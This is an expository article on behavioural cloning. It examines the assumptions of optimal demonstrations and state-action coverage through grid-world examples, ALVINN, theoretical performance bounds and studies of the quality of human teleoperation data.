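# Behavioural cloning's two core assumptions: optimal demonstrations and full coverage of states and actions

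## What behavioural cloning is and what it is said to assume

Behavioural cloning is the use of supervised learning to copy a decision-maker. Somebody records the actions a person or program took in a long series of situations, and a learning algorithm fits a function that predicts the action from the situation. The learner does not act during training and gets no score for its performance. Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning, the family of methods that teach a task by example, and engineers have used it for cars, helicopters, robot arms and game-playing programs. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) also counts text generation by language models as an application of imitation learning, with each next word as an action.

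Textbooks usually list two assumptions for behavioural cloning. One is that the demonstrator (whoever or whatever produced the recorded actions) acts optimally for the task. The other is that the data cover the states and actions the learner will need. In their strongest forms, these assumptions contradict each other.

### A robot on a grid

In a simple example task, a robot starts in the bottom-left cell of a five-by-five grid and has to reach a charger in the top-right cell. The *state* is the cell the robot occupies. In every state it has four *actions* (north, south, east and west), and moving into the outer wall leaves it in place. Each move earns a *reward* of −1. One attempt is an *episode*, and the ordered record of its states and actions is a *trajectory*. The number of decisions in the episode is the *horizon*, H, and the total reward is the *return*. The shortest route takes eight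 moves, so the best possible return is −8.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. "East until the wall, then north" and "roll a four-sided die" are both policies. A policy's *visitation distribution* is how often it brings the robot into each cell. The east-then-north policy chooses actions in eight cells and never enters sixteen others.

A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, rewards, a horizon, a starting state and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot reached that state.

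Chance can enter such a process through the environment or through the demonstrator. The environment is *stochastic* if the same action in the same state can have different results, as when a robot on a wet floor tries to go north and slides east. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives a two-cell example in which a move off hard ground succeeds with probability 0.8 and fails with probability 0.2. The demonstrator may be random even on a dry floor, where every move works as intended, as when an operator leaves the same cell northwards on some days and eastwards on others. An analyst can tell the cases apart in the records. Different next states after the same state and action point to the environment, while different actions in the same state point to the demonstrator or to something the operator saw that the records omit.

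### The cloning loss

Demonstrations arrive as trajectories. Cloning cuts them into M separate pairs of a state sⱼ and the action aⱼ that the demonstrator took there, and then looks for the policy parameters θ (the weights of a neural network, say) that make the following quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = −(1/M) Σⱼ ln π(aⱼ | sⱼ, θ)

Here π(aⱼ | sⱼ, θ) is the probability that the policy with parameters θ gives to the recorded action in the recorded state, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over all M pairs. The whole expression is called the *negative log-likelihood*. A pair adds little to the sum when the policy gives the recorded action a high probability. It adds 0.11 at a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01. At a probability of zero, the loss is infinite. Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent, taking small steps computed on random batches of pairs.

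Santana derives the formula by treating the pairs as independent, multiplying their probabilities and taking the logarithm, and concedes that consecutive moves in one trajectory are not independent. The derivation does not need that much. The probability of a whole trajectory τ is

p(τ) = p(s₀) · Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

and the logarithm turns this product into a sum in which only the policy terms contain θ. The starting state and the transition rule drop out as constants, and the same loss remains. This is also why cloning needs no model of the environment, however random the environment may be.

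The formula also contains no rewards, so L(θ) does not depend on whether aⱼ was a good action. If an operator left a cell by going north seven times and east three times, the best-fitting policy goes north from that cell with probability 0.7 and east with probability 0.3, even if east leads into a ditch.

For continuous actions such as a steering angle, the usual substitute is the mean squared distance between the predicted and the recorded action, as in *Ratatouille* (Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2025), a work on robots that move among pedestrians. A known weakness of squared error is that it favours the mean of the recorded actions. If half the drivers pass a tree on the left and half on the right, the mean action is to steer at the tree. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes this averaging of incompatible strategies as one motive for policies that represent a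 whole distribution over actions. Better demonstrators would not fix the averaging problem, since both ways round the tree may be equally good.

### ALVINN

The standard early example is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1989) trained the first version on 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes rather than on a person's driving, with the correct curve back to the road centre as the target for each scene. The drawing program varied the van's position relative to the road centre, among other things, so the training scenes included off-centre views. After training, the van could follow a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. Pomerleau already hoped to train the network on a human driver's steering, and warned that it would then also need to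 be shown how to return to the centre after a mistake.

The drawn scenes took about six hours to compute, and roads with several lanes would have needed a much more complex drawing program. So in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained the network on a person's driving instead, with the camera image as input and the person's current steering direction as target. This is behavioural cloning in the present sense, and it had the predicted problem. A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no views from near the edge and no examples of steering back.

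To supply the missing views, the software made fourteen more images from each camera image, showing the road as it would look with the van up to 1.25 metres to the side and turned by up to six degrees. It used a simple geometric rule to correct the steering label for each new image, choosing the direction that would bring the displaced van to the point, a fixed distance ahead, that the driver had been heading for. After about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer the van at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

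The data had to cover more than different positions on the road. On one poorly marked dirt road with a ditch on the right, the network learned to steer by the ditch. It drove well in the direction it was trained in but swerved from side to side when driving the other way, with the ditch on the left.

The human driver also made mistakes. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau kept a working set of 200 images and replaced fifteen at a time. He picked five of the fifteen at random so that the set would not fill up with moments when the driver had briefly steered wrong.

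### The two assumptions

Santana writes that cloning assumes the expert "acts optimally" and that the correct action for any state can be inferred from the data. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, require only "optimal, or at least good, behavior" for imitation learning in general. The quality of the demonstrations matters because a clone learns the demonstrator's faults too. If an operator still detours around a puddle that dried up last week and takes twelve moves to reach the charger, a perfect clone also takes twelve. Human demonstrators overshoot turns, hesitate and move a joystick in jerks, and minimising the loss trains the clone to do the same.

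Yet the theory of cloning can do without an optimal demonstrator. Foster and colleagues let the demonstrator follow any policy whatever, and ask only how close the clone's expected return comes to the demonstrator's. A line of arithmetic shows how this squares with the textbooks:

best return − clone's return = (best return − demonstrator's return) + (demonstrator's return − clone's return)

If the demonstrations are optimal, the first bracket is zero. Optimality makes the demonstrator worth copying but does not by itself make the copy accurate, and a mediocre demonstrator with consistent behaviour may be easier to copy than a brilliant one. Coverage affects the second bracket, which performance bounds for cloning try to control.

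Papers usually state the coverage assumption more loosely. *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) says that conventional methods such as cloning often need expert data with "sufficient coverage over the state-action space", which it calls prohibitively expensive for many real applications. If the operator on the grid always drives east and then north, sixteen cells have no record. The loss contains no term for those cells, so every choice of action there fits the data equally well. A lookup table would have to pick at random, while a neural network extrapolates from the cells it has data for. The extrapolation is sometimes sensible, but a low training loss is no evidence of whether it is.

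Real clones enter those cells, though a perfect clone on a dry floor never would. Santana lists the reasons: the network may be too small to reproduce the demonstrator exactly, there may be too few demonstrations, the environment may be random, the sensors may be noisy, or the controls may be slow. One wrong move then leads to a cell without data, where another wrong move is more likely. ALVINN's shifted images were meant to prevent this *compounding error*. Gammelli and colleagues give a larger-scale example, in which a robot that has learned from an expert to turn right at a particular junction has learned nothing about the junctions the expert never passed. They also think that collecting data on every state a robot might meet is impractical.

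Such statements leave unclear how much coverage is "sufficient". It could mean coverage of the states the demonstrator visits, the states the clone will visit, all states, or all state-action pairs. The last reading is the strongest and the one that conflicts with the assumption of optimal demonstrations.

### Why the strongest forms conflict

Excluding the charger, where the episode ends, the grid has 24 cells with four actions each, or 96 state-action pairs. A deterministic demonstrator takes one action per cell, so the data can contain at most 24 pairs, a quarter of the total, even if it starts from every cell and is recorded indefinitely. If it always starts from the same corner on a dry floor, the data contain eight. A wet floor would scatter the robot over more cells but would not add a second action in any of them, so the maximum would still be a quarter. With thirty actions, the number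 of steering directions in ALVINN's later output layer, the maximum would be one thirtieth.

An optimal demonstrator may vary its choice where several moves are equally good. On the dry grid, north and east both shorten the route in sixteen cells, and only one move does so in the remaining eight. The maximum number of state-action pairs that optimal demonstrations can cover therefore rises to 40 out of 96. The other 56 pairs are moves that waste time, so an optimal demonstrator never makes them. If even one state has an inferior action, no set of purely optimal demonstrations can contain every pair.

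Data that contained every state-action pair would be of little use for behavioural cloning. If each of the four actions appears equally often in every cell, the policy that minimises the loss gives each action a probability of one quarter, and the robot moves at random. Such data suit offline reinforcement learning, which also learns from a fixed dataset but can use rewards to tell good actions from bad. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) places expert data and uniform-coverage data at opposite ends of a range, with imitation suited to the first and standard offline reinforcement learning to the second.

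Missing actions do harm a clone in one situation, when reinforcement learning is meant to improve it later by trying out the actions it takes. If a demonstrator varies its actions, a small sample may leave out one of the good ones. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) points out that a standard clone will then never take that action. Mixing in random actions restores the missing ones but makes the policy worse.

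For plain copying, the useful data cover the states that the clone itself will reach, each paired with a good action, rather than every state-action pair. Optimal demonstrations from a single starting point may not provide this coverage, although it is mathematically possible for them to do so. DAgger, a later procedure, collects such data by having the demonstrator label the states that the learner reaches. ALVINN generated them by altering images to show the road from a metre off the line and pairing them with the steering that leads back, so no driver had to leave the line.

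## What the performance guarantees require

Theorems about behavioural cloning bound how much return the clone loses, in most cases only relative to the demonstrator. They differ in what they require of the data and in how the bound grows with the horizon H. Unless another scale is mentioned, each decision below earns a reward between 0 and 1, so an episode's return is at most H.

### The quadratic bound

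The best-known result, from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010), relates the clone's lost return to its error rate, ε. It concerns a deterministic demonstrator, one that always takes the same action in the same state. The error rate is the probability that the clone's action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over the H steps of the demonstrator's own episodes.

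1. Start the clone and the demonstrator in the same state, and let chance in the environment fall out the same way for both. They stay together as long as they choose the same actions.
2. Up to the first disagreement, the clone is therefore in a state that the demonstrator also reaches. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step t is at most εₜ, the clone's error rate at step t of the demonstrator's episodes.
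3. At that moment H − t + 1 rewards are still to come, and the clone can lose at most one point on each.
4. The expected loss is then at most Σₜ εₜ(H − t + 1), which is no more than H · Σₜ εₜ. Since the H values of εₜ average to ε, the limit is H²ε.

One factor of H counts the occasions for a first mistake, and the other counts the rewards at stake after it.

Suppose an episode has 100 decisions and the clone errs on 1% of them, independently at each step. If one mistake forfeits the current reward and all later ones, the clone loses about 37 of its 100 points on average. If each mistake costs one point and has no further effect, it loses about 1. The same arithmetic for other horizons, still at an error rate of 1%, gives these losses in points:

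| Decisions per episode (H) | Each mistake costs one point | One mistake forfeits the rest | H²ε, or H if that is smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 200 | 2 | 114 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 | 1,000 |

The right-hand column shows a weakness of the theorem. With 100 decisions and a 1% error rate, the limit on the loss is 100 points, which is every point available, so the theorem guarantees nothing. It is informative only when Hε is well below 1 and most episodes contain no mistake. At an error rate of 0.1%, the limit for 100 decisions is 10 points, while the actual loss in the unforgiving task is about 5.

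Quadratic growth can also occur without a catastrophe. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. The model receives the correct previous item during training but its own prediction in use. With a 1% error rate in training, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 29 wrong items in a sequence of 100. The formula fits a chain of yes-or-no items in which one mistake makes every later item wrong until a second mistake reverses it.

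Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes a linear model that learned to steer in a racing video game from recordings of a person's play. Its error on held-out frames was close to its training error, but it still failed three or four times per lap because each small deviation led to images that were rare in the recordings. Bagnell also advises reading the horizon in the bound as an *effective* horizon, the number of decisions over which one mistake can keep causing harm. For a task that resets itself every few seconds, this number may be far smaller than the episode length.

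The quadratic bound requires a low error rate on new states from the demonstrator's episodes, which a low training loss does not guarantee. It does not require optimal demonstrations or data on states that the demonstrator avoids.

### Mistakes that the demonstrator could repair

In many tasks a single wrong action does limited harm. Ross and colleagues measure this harm by u, the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. A task is *recoverable* if u is small and does not grow with the horizon. On the dry grid a wrong move adds at most two moves, the wrong one and one to undo it, so u = 2. Next to a ditch that the robot cannot get out of, u may be as large as the number of steps left in the episode.

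With this number, the limit on the loss becomes uHε′, where ε′ is the clone's error rate on the states that the clone itself visits. The proof uses a series of mixed policies in which the clone makes the first t decisions and the demonstrator makes the rest, with t rising from 0 to H. Each increase of t by one gives the clone one more decision, in a state that the clone has reached. If the clone makes the same choice as the demonstrator would, nothing changes. Otherwise, the loss is at most u. Since the clone errs at rate ε′, the H changes together add at most uHε′ to the loss. With u = 2, 100 decisions and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 2 points.

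The difference between ε and ε′ matters because cloning trains on the demonstrator's states, and held-out demonstrations measure only ε. A clone can have a low ε and still choose wrongly in every cell off the usual route, although the demonstrator could return from any of them in two moves. A recoverable environment therefore helps a clone only if the data also show how to recover, as ALVINN's shifted images did.

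If u is itself of order H, the limit is quadratic again, even for a learner with data on its own states.

### States missing from the data

Both bounds so far assume a given error rate. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) work out the error rate from the number of demonstrations. Their task has a finite set of states S, and their clone is a lookup table. For each state and time step, the table copies the demonstrator's recorded action, or picks any action if there is no record. A state that appears in the demonstrations only at step 3 therefore counts as missing at step 7.

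If the demonstrator is deterministic, such a clone makes no mistakes in recorded states. Its error rate is at most the *missing mass*, the probability that the demonstrator is in an unrecorded state at a given step of a new episode. If the demonstrator occupies a state at that step with probability p, all N recorded trajectories miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the state contributes p(1 − p)ᴺ to the expected missing mass. This contribution is small for common states, which the recordings almost certainly contain, and for very rare states, which the demonstrator hardly ever visits. It is largest near p = 1/N and never exceeds 4/(9N). Summed over |S| states, the expected error rate is at most 4|S|/(9N), and the quadratic bound then gives an expected loss of order |S|H²/N.

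For 1,000 states and 100 decisions, this calculation guarantees an error rate of 1% after about 44,000 trajectories and a loss below one point after about 4.4 million. Real tasks may need far fewer, since states that the demonstrator never visits add nothing to the sum. On the dry grid, one trajectory is enough if the demonstrator always goes east and then north.

In the worst case, however, no other method can do better than order |S|H²/N. Rajaraman and colleagues prove this with a task in which any wrong action leads to a dead end without rewards, while the right action leads to a new randomly drawn state. All but two of the states are so rare that N demonstrations are likely to miss some of them at any given step, and the learner has to guess when it meets a missed state. Questioning the demonstrator during practice doesn't help, because the learner gains no useful information in the dead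 end and can see more states only by following the demonstrator. DAgger relies on such questions, but its advantage over cloning depends on recoverability, so it has none in this task.

This negative result is stronger than Ross and Bagnell's. They constructed a task in which a policy with error rate ε loses return in proportion to H²ε, but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning would learn that task perfectly from one trajectory. The example shows that some policies with a low error rate perform badly, but it doesn't show that cloning would produce such a policy.

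When the demonstrator acts at random, the lookup table plays each action in a state as often as it appears in the recordings of that state. The bound then grows only by a factor of log N. It does not depend on the number of available actions, even though more actions mean more frequencies to estimate. The proof avoids the estimation problem by comparing two hypothetical policies. In each state, one policy repeats the action from the first trajectory that visited the state, or uses the demonstrator's policy if no trajectory did. Its return, averaged over the datasets the demonstrator might have produced, equals the demonstrator's. The other policy picks a random action in unrecorded states instead, and its average return equals the clone's. The two policies differ only after reaching an unrecorded state, so the clone's average loss comes entirely from missing states.

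A learner that knows the transition rule can improve on the bounds in the table because it can compute where its own actions lead. For a deterministic demonstrator, Rajaraman and colleagues use this to lower the loss to order |S|H^(3/2)/N. Plain cloning does not use the transition rule.

### A demonstrator that differs from the optimal policy

A theorem that compares a clone with the best possible policy has to account for the demonstrator's quality. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) does this with the *concentrability coefficient* C*. C* is the largest value of d*(s, a)/μ(s, a) over all state-action pairs, where d*(s, a) is the share of the optimal policy's decisions that consist of taking action a in state s, and μ(s, a) is the share of the data with that pair.

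As an example, let a robot go east from its starting cell to a junction, north to a doorway and north again to the charger. In five of six recorded episodes the operator took this three-move route. In the sixth the operator went east at the junction and needed five moves in all. The six episodes contain 20 pairs:

| State and action | Share of the optimal policy's moves | Share of the data | Ratio |
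|---|---|---|---|
| Start, east | 1/3 | 6/20 | 1.11 |
| Junction, north | 1/3 | 5/20 | 1.33 |
| Doorway, north | 1/3 | 5/20 | 1.33 |
| Junction, east | 0 | 1/20 | 0 |
| Three later moves of the detour | 0 | 1/20 each | 0 |

Here C* is 1.33. Both columns of shares add up to 1, so the largest ratio is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if the columns are identical. If the doorway were missing from the data, the ratio in that row would be infinite, and so would C*. Pairs that the optimal policy never uses have a ratio of zero, so their absence from the data does not raise C*.

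Up to constants and logarithms, the clone's expected shortfall from the optimal policy is at most

(C* − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N.

Kumar and colleagues cap the return of a whole episode at 1, as in a task with a single reward for success. This removes one factor of H compared with the lookup-table bound. Their N counts individual state-action pairs rather than trajectories. Their H is an effective horizon, equal to 1/(1 − γ), where γ is a discount factor that makes each reward count a little less than one a step earlier. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of 100. (The shares in the table above ignore discounting.)

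The part with N is the performance lost to missing states, and it shrinks as the dataset grows. More recordings do not reduce the part with C*, which is the performance lost because the demonstrator does not behave like the optimal policy. For example, a perfect clone trained on a million episodes by the same operator would still take the detour one time in six.

At a horizon of 100, even a small mismatch, with a C* of 1.02, brings the C* part of the formula to 1, the whole achievable return. The actual loss can be much smaller than the formula allows. In the detour example, if only the short route earns the reward, the clone loses 1/6, or about 0.17, whereas the formula with H = 3 allows a loss of 0.5. A clone may therefore still do reasonably well when C* is large, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

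C* also depends on more than the demonstrator's skill. Kumar and colleagues note that it can exceed 1 even if the demonstrator acts optimally in every state, for instance because the robot starts from different places in use than during recording. Ties between optimal actions can raise it as well. Suppose two routes are equally good and the demonstrator alternates between them. If the analyst compares the data with an optimal policy that always takes the left route, some ratios will be close to 2 even though the demonstrator made no mistakes. Since the theorem holds for any optimal policy, the analyst should pick the one that most resembles the data. Offline reinforcement learning, which can use rewards, tolerates a larger C*.

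### Matching any demonstrator with the log loss

Foster and colleagues return to the gap between the clone and an arbitrary demonstrator, and allow policies much more general than lookup tables. Their main condition is *realizability*, which means that the policy class Π must contain the demonstrator's policy. Π is the set of all policies the learner can represent, such as those given by every setting of a network's weights. Given n trajectories, the argument is as follows.

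1. Minimising the cloning loss, also called the *log loss*, selects the policy in Π under which the recorded trajectories are most probable.
2. Standard statistics on such maximum-likelihood estimates then limits the distance between the clone's distribution of trajectories, P, and the demonstrator's, Q. The measure is the squared *Hellinger distance*, D² = Σ(√P(τ) − √Q(τ))², with the sum over all trajectories τ. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they do not overlap. With probability at least 1 − δ, D² is at most 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. Infinite classes need a substitute for this number.
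3. The return lies between 0 and H, so the difference in expected return is at most H times the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, set out how this distance depends on D. It is of order D² for a deterministic demonstrator and of order D for a random one.

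The resulting loss is of order H ln|Π|/n for a deterministic demonstrator and H√(ln|Π|/n) for a random one. With a million policies in the class, 10,000 trajectories, 100 decisions per episode and δ = 0.05, D² is at most 0.0034 and D is at most 0.058. Up to constant factors, the clone loses about 0.3 points out of 100 if the demonstrator is deterministic and about 6 if it is random.

The horizon now appears only once in the bound, so the loss as a fraction of the achievable return does not depend on it. The quadratic bound multiplies the error rate by H to limit the probability that an episode contains any mistake, and by H again to account for the reward that could be lost. Foster and colleagues limit the probability of any mistake directly, at about ln|Π|/n. Longer episodes give more chances for a mistake, but each trajectory also supplies more training pairs, and the two effects cancel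 if the policy applies the same rule at every step.

With |A| actions, a table with separate entries for each time step has |A| to the power |S|H possible settings, so ln|Π| equals |S|H ln|A| and the bound on the loss is |S|H² ln|A|/n. Apart from the factor ln|A|, this matches the lookup-table bound. Much of the apparent disagreement between linear and quadratic bounds therefore comes from how much the learner can infer about one time step from data on another.

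The guarantees also depend on the choice of loss. Foster and colleagues found that, even under realizability, guarantees for squared error and simple counts of mistakes can scale worse with the horizon, as Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. Neither loss equals the likelihood of a trajectory, so step 1 of the argument does not apply to them.

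The square root for random demonstrators arises because frequencies are hard to estimate. If the demonstrator is deterministic, a single contrary action eliminates a candidate policy. If an operator instead turns left half the time, the share of left turns in 100 recordings of that junction will typically be off by about five percentage points, and halving this error takes four times as many recordings. This is consistent with the faster rate that Rajaraman and colleagues prove for random demonstrators, because their rate concerns the average over possible datasets, in which clones that turn the better way too often make up for those that turn the worse way too often. An engineer with only one dataset can't rely on this averaging.

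Such an error in frequency reduces return only if one turn is better than the other. If two routes from a junction are equally good, a clone that turns left 55% of the time gets the same return as the demonstrator. Cao and Xie therefore describe the square-root rate as unavoidable if the demonstrator may be suboptimal. The guarantee does not require optimality, but a random demonstrator can take fewer demonstrations to match if it is optimal.

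When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, a clone never reproduces the recorded number exactly, and guarantees need further conditions on the stability of the system and the smoothness of the policy. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), part of the difficulty is that fitting demonstrations gives assurance about a clone's behaviour only near the demonstrated trajectories.

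### When the policy class does not contain the demonstrator

Bagnell considered realizability "generally far too strict", and it can fail for ordinary reasons. The network may be too small, or the demonstrator may remember the last minute while the clone receives only the current image. Rohatgi and colleagues add the example of a small language model trained to copy a larger one. They then ask how close the clone comes to the best policy in its class, and find that the answer again depends on the horizon.

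In one construction, the best policy in the class has a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the demonstrator, while the policy with the lowest log loss has one of order ε²H. With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, the best policy would lose at most 1% of the achievable return, but the guarantee for the cloned policy only limits the loss to roughly 10%, however many demonstrations it gets. In a worse case, an otherwise excellent policy gives probability zero to one recorded action, so its log loss is infinite and training selects a policy that is mediocre everywhere instead.

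Rohatgi and colleagues fix the worst of this by smoothing the loss, which requires access to the demonstrator's action probabilities, and by using a new form of cross-validation. The clone's squared distance is then at most about H times that of the best policy. They also prove that no loss made up of a separate term for each step, including the losses used by interactive methods, can bring this factor below order H in general.

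The data contain enough information to avoid the factor. The ρ-estimator, a statistical method that compares whole trajectory distributions, keeps the factor constant, but it requires an optimisation that is impractical for large models. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can make the factor grow more slowly than every power of H, even for a simple class of models with fixed features. If there are only two possible actions, a polynomial-time algorithm can divide H by any chosen constant, though this takes more computation.

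This may explain why, as Bagnell reports of the racing game, no amount of training data brought the cloned linear model up to the level that DAgger reached with the same kind of model. Under realizability, more demonstrations should have closed the gap. A good linear policy evidently existed, so the gap probably remained because the person's steering was not linear, and the linear model closest to it on the person's frames was not the one that drove best.

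Other recent papers change the goal or how data is collected. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) also calls realizability impractical, and seeks a policy that performs well under every reward function in a given class, even if it can't copy every action. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), which studies imitation after the environment's dynamics have changed, measures how poorly a policy class fits by the probability that its best policy deviates from the demonstrator at least once in an episode. The paper's guarantees weaken gradually as this probability rises. However, the measure is demanding for long tasks, because a policy with an independent 1% chance of erring at each decision will deviate in about 63% of episodes with 100 decisions.

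Noise in the demonstrator's answers causes a separate problem. For this case, *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) favours on-policy distillation, in which the demonstrator labels states that the learner reaches. The guarantee for one of the paper's algorithms contains a term H ln|Π|/n. Another procedure removes the H under an additional condition, but the amount of data it requires grows in proportion to |Π| instead of ln|Π|. For a class of a million policies, that is a factor of a million instead of about 14.

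### Kinds of coverage, from weakest to strongest

The theorems rely on very different kinds of coverage. The following table starts with the least demanding.

| What the data must cover | Where the requirement appears | Further conditions or costs |
|---|---|---|
| A sample of the demonstrator's trajectories, from which the clone can generalise | Foster and colleagues; Ross and Bagnell | Realizability for the former; a low error rate on new demonstrator states and a factor of H² for the latter |
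| Nearly every state that the demonstrator reaches, at each time step | Rajaraman and colleagues | No generalisation between states; a factor of H² |
| Every state-action pair that the optimal policy uses, in nearly the same proportions | Kumar and colleagues | C* very close to 1 for a useful guarantee |
| The states that the clone reaches, including those after its mistakes | Ross and colleagues, for recoverable tasks | A low error rate on those states |
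| Every state | None of these cloning bounds | Correct actions everywhere would keep the error rate low wherever the clone went |
| Every state-action pair | Some analyses of offline reinforcement learning | Rewards in the data |

The order is not strict in the middle. An optimal demonstrator visits the same states as the optimal policy. But a bad demonstrator can record every state it visits and still leave C* infinite, because it never takes one of the optimal actions. The data would then be enough to match the demonstrator but would contain no information about how to match the optimum.

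Demonstrations that covered every state would include any state the clone might reach, but Bagnell doubts that this is feasible. The set of possible camera images is too large, and perhaps no policy in the class could handle all of them. In one comparison, Kumar and colleagues assume a minimum number of records for every state-action pair to show that offline reinforcement learning can do at least as well as cloning. None of the guarantees for cloning itself requires that assumption.

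An engineer can estimate the clone's error rate on the demonstrator's states from held-out recordings. To estimate it on the states the clone reaches, the engineer has to run the clone and find out what the demonstrator would have done in those states.

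## Collecting demonstrations from people

The bounds on cloning usually assume that the demonstrator follows a fixed policy that picks an action from the current state. People fit this assumption badly because they hesitate, differ in skill, choose between equally good methods and follow plans that are not recorded. They also keep to familiar paths, which leaves most states without data.

### Teleoperation, driving logs and play

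In *teleoperation*, a person controls a robot with hand controllers, a virtual-reality headset, an exoskeleton or a small six-axis joystick. A computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands many times per second. Some operators stand next to the robot, while others see only what its cameras show. The largest open collection described in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) holds 3,500 hours of teleoperation, with more than 130,000 episodes across 195 tasks. Private collections can be far larger. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) draws on about 207,000 hours.

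Driving logs take less effort to collect, because the driver would be on the road anyway. Like ALVINN's recordings, they mostly show uneventful driving near the middle of the lane.

In recorded *play*, people handle objects as they please, with no assigned task. *MimicPlay* (2023), for example, uses human play to teach robots tasks with many stages. Play tends to cover more states, and more actions in each state, than demonstrations of one task. But an action can only be optimal for a task, so the learner needs a goal from another source.

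### Faults in successful demonstrations

Many faults in teleoperated data come from the equipment. If the video lags, the operator notices an overshoot only after it has happened, waits for the picture to catch up and then reverses. Maniformer measured this effect in simulation by asking operators to bring a robot hand to a target two centimetres wide. With no added delay, they took about 13 seconds on average. An extra 200 milliseconds doubled the time to 26 seconds, and 800 milliseconds raised it to about 62. The operators still completed the task, so a success label would not have revealed the problem.

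Cloned policies reproduce some of these faults more closely than others. The policies that the team trained on demonstrations with detours kept about 90% of the extra path length but only 45% of the extra jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration). This may be because jerks vary from one recording to the next and partly cancel out in training, while detours have a common direction. With detours in 80% of the data, the robot worked 29% more slowly.

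Operators' skill also changes over time. Six operators who controlled the robot through a flat screen started at roughly 180 to 400 successful items per hour and reached 790 to 1,030 after five to seven weeks. Novices tended to move one part of the robot at a time, while experienced operators moved several at once. A dataset recorded over those weeks therefore mixes different skill levels and ways of moving, even if the same six people recorded all of it.

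### Two good routes and a bad average

Skilled people still disagree about method, like the drivers who pass the same tree on different sides. Suppose that half of them steer 10 degrees to the left and the other half 10 degrees to the right. A clone that predicts a single angle x has a mean squared error of

½(x − 10)² + ½(x + 10)² = x² + 100,

which is smallest at x = 0, straight at the tree. A million more recordings would leave the minimum where it is. A bell-shaped distribution over angles does not help either, since the best fit is centred on zero and makes the fatal angle the most likely one.

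A policy that can represent two separate peaks avoids this. It gives each side a probability of one half, and every angle it draws misses the tree. *Diffusion* and *flow* policies, which turn random noise into an action in small steps, can represent such distributions. But a clone that decides afresh at every moment keeps choosing a side, whereas a driver chooses only once.

Say the car makes ten decisions before it reaches the tree, each decision moves it 20 centimetres sideways, and it needs one metre to get past. A driver who keeps to one side moves two metres. A clone that picks a side at random each time gets past only if at least eight of the ten picks agree, which happens 11% of the time. This calculation assumes that the camera image does not show which side the car has begun to take, as is the case where the recorded left and right tracks overlap. Once the tracks separate, images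 from the left-hand track are paired only with steering left, and the clone stops switching sides.

### Skill and success on robomimic

The standard measurements of operator skill come from *robomimic*, a public set of tasks and demonstrations for robot arms. For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations of each task. For a second dataset, six operators recorded 50 each. Two were experienced ("better"), two adequate ("okay") and two inexperienced ("worse"). In the Square task, the arm picks up a square nut and places it on a rod. In the easier Can task, it moves a drinks can from one bin to another.

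In *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023) cloned each group separately and measured several properties of the data. Their results for Square are below.

| Operators | Demonstrations | Clone's success | Average length in steps | Action variance | State similarity (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proficient | 200 | 58% | 150 | 0.073 | 0.82 |
| Better | 100 | 36% | 190 | 0.062 | 1.8 |
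| Okay | 100 | 12% | 250 | 0.099 | 1.7 |
| Worse | 100 | 2% | 350 | 0.061 | 1.2 |

On Can, the success rates were 96%, 56%, 40% and 22% in the same order. The "proficient" set is twice as large as the "better" set and shares some data with it, so the difference between their results reflects both skill and quantity. The remaining groups are the same size, so the fall from 36% to 2% on Square comes from the demonstrations themselves.

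The ranking of the groups is more reliable than the percentages. Mandlekar and colleagues had also trained plain clones on these groups' demonstrations, and the clones succeeded on Square in 59%, 27% and 22% of attempts for "better", "okay" and "worse". Each figure is the average of the best checkpoints from three training runs. The ranking is the same as above, but the success rate for the "worse" group is eleven times as high.

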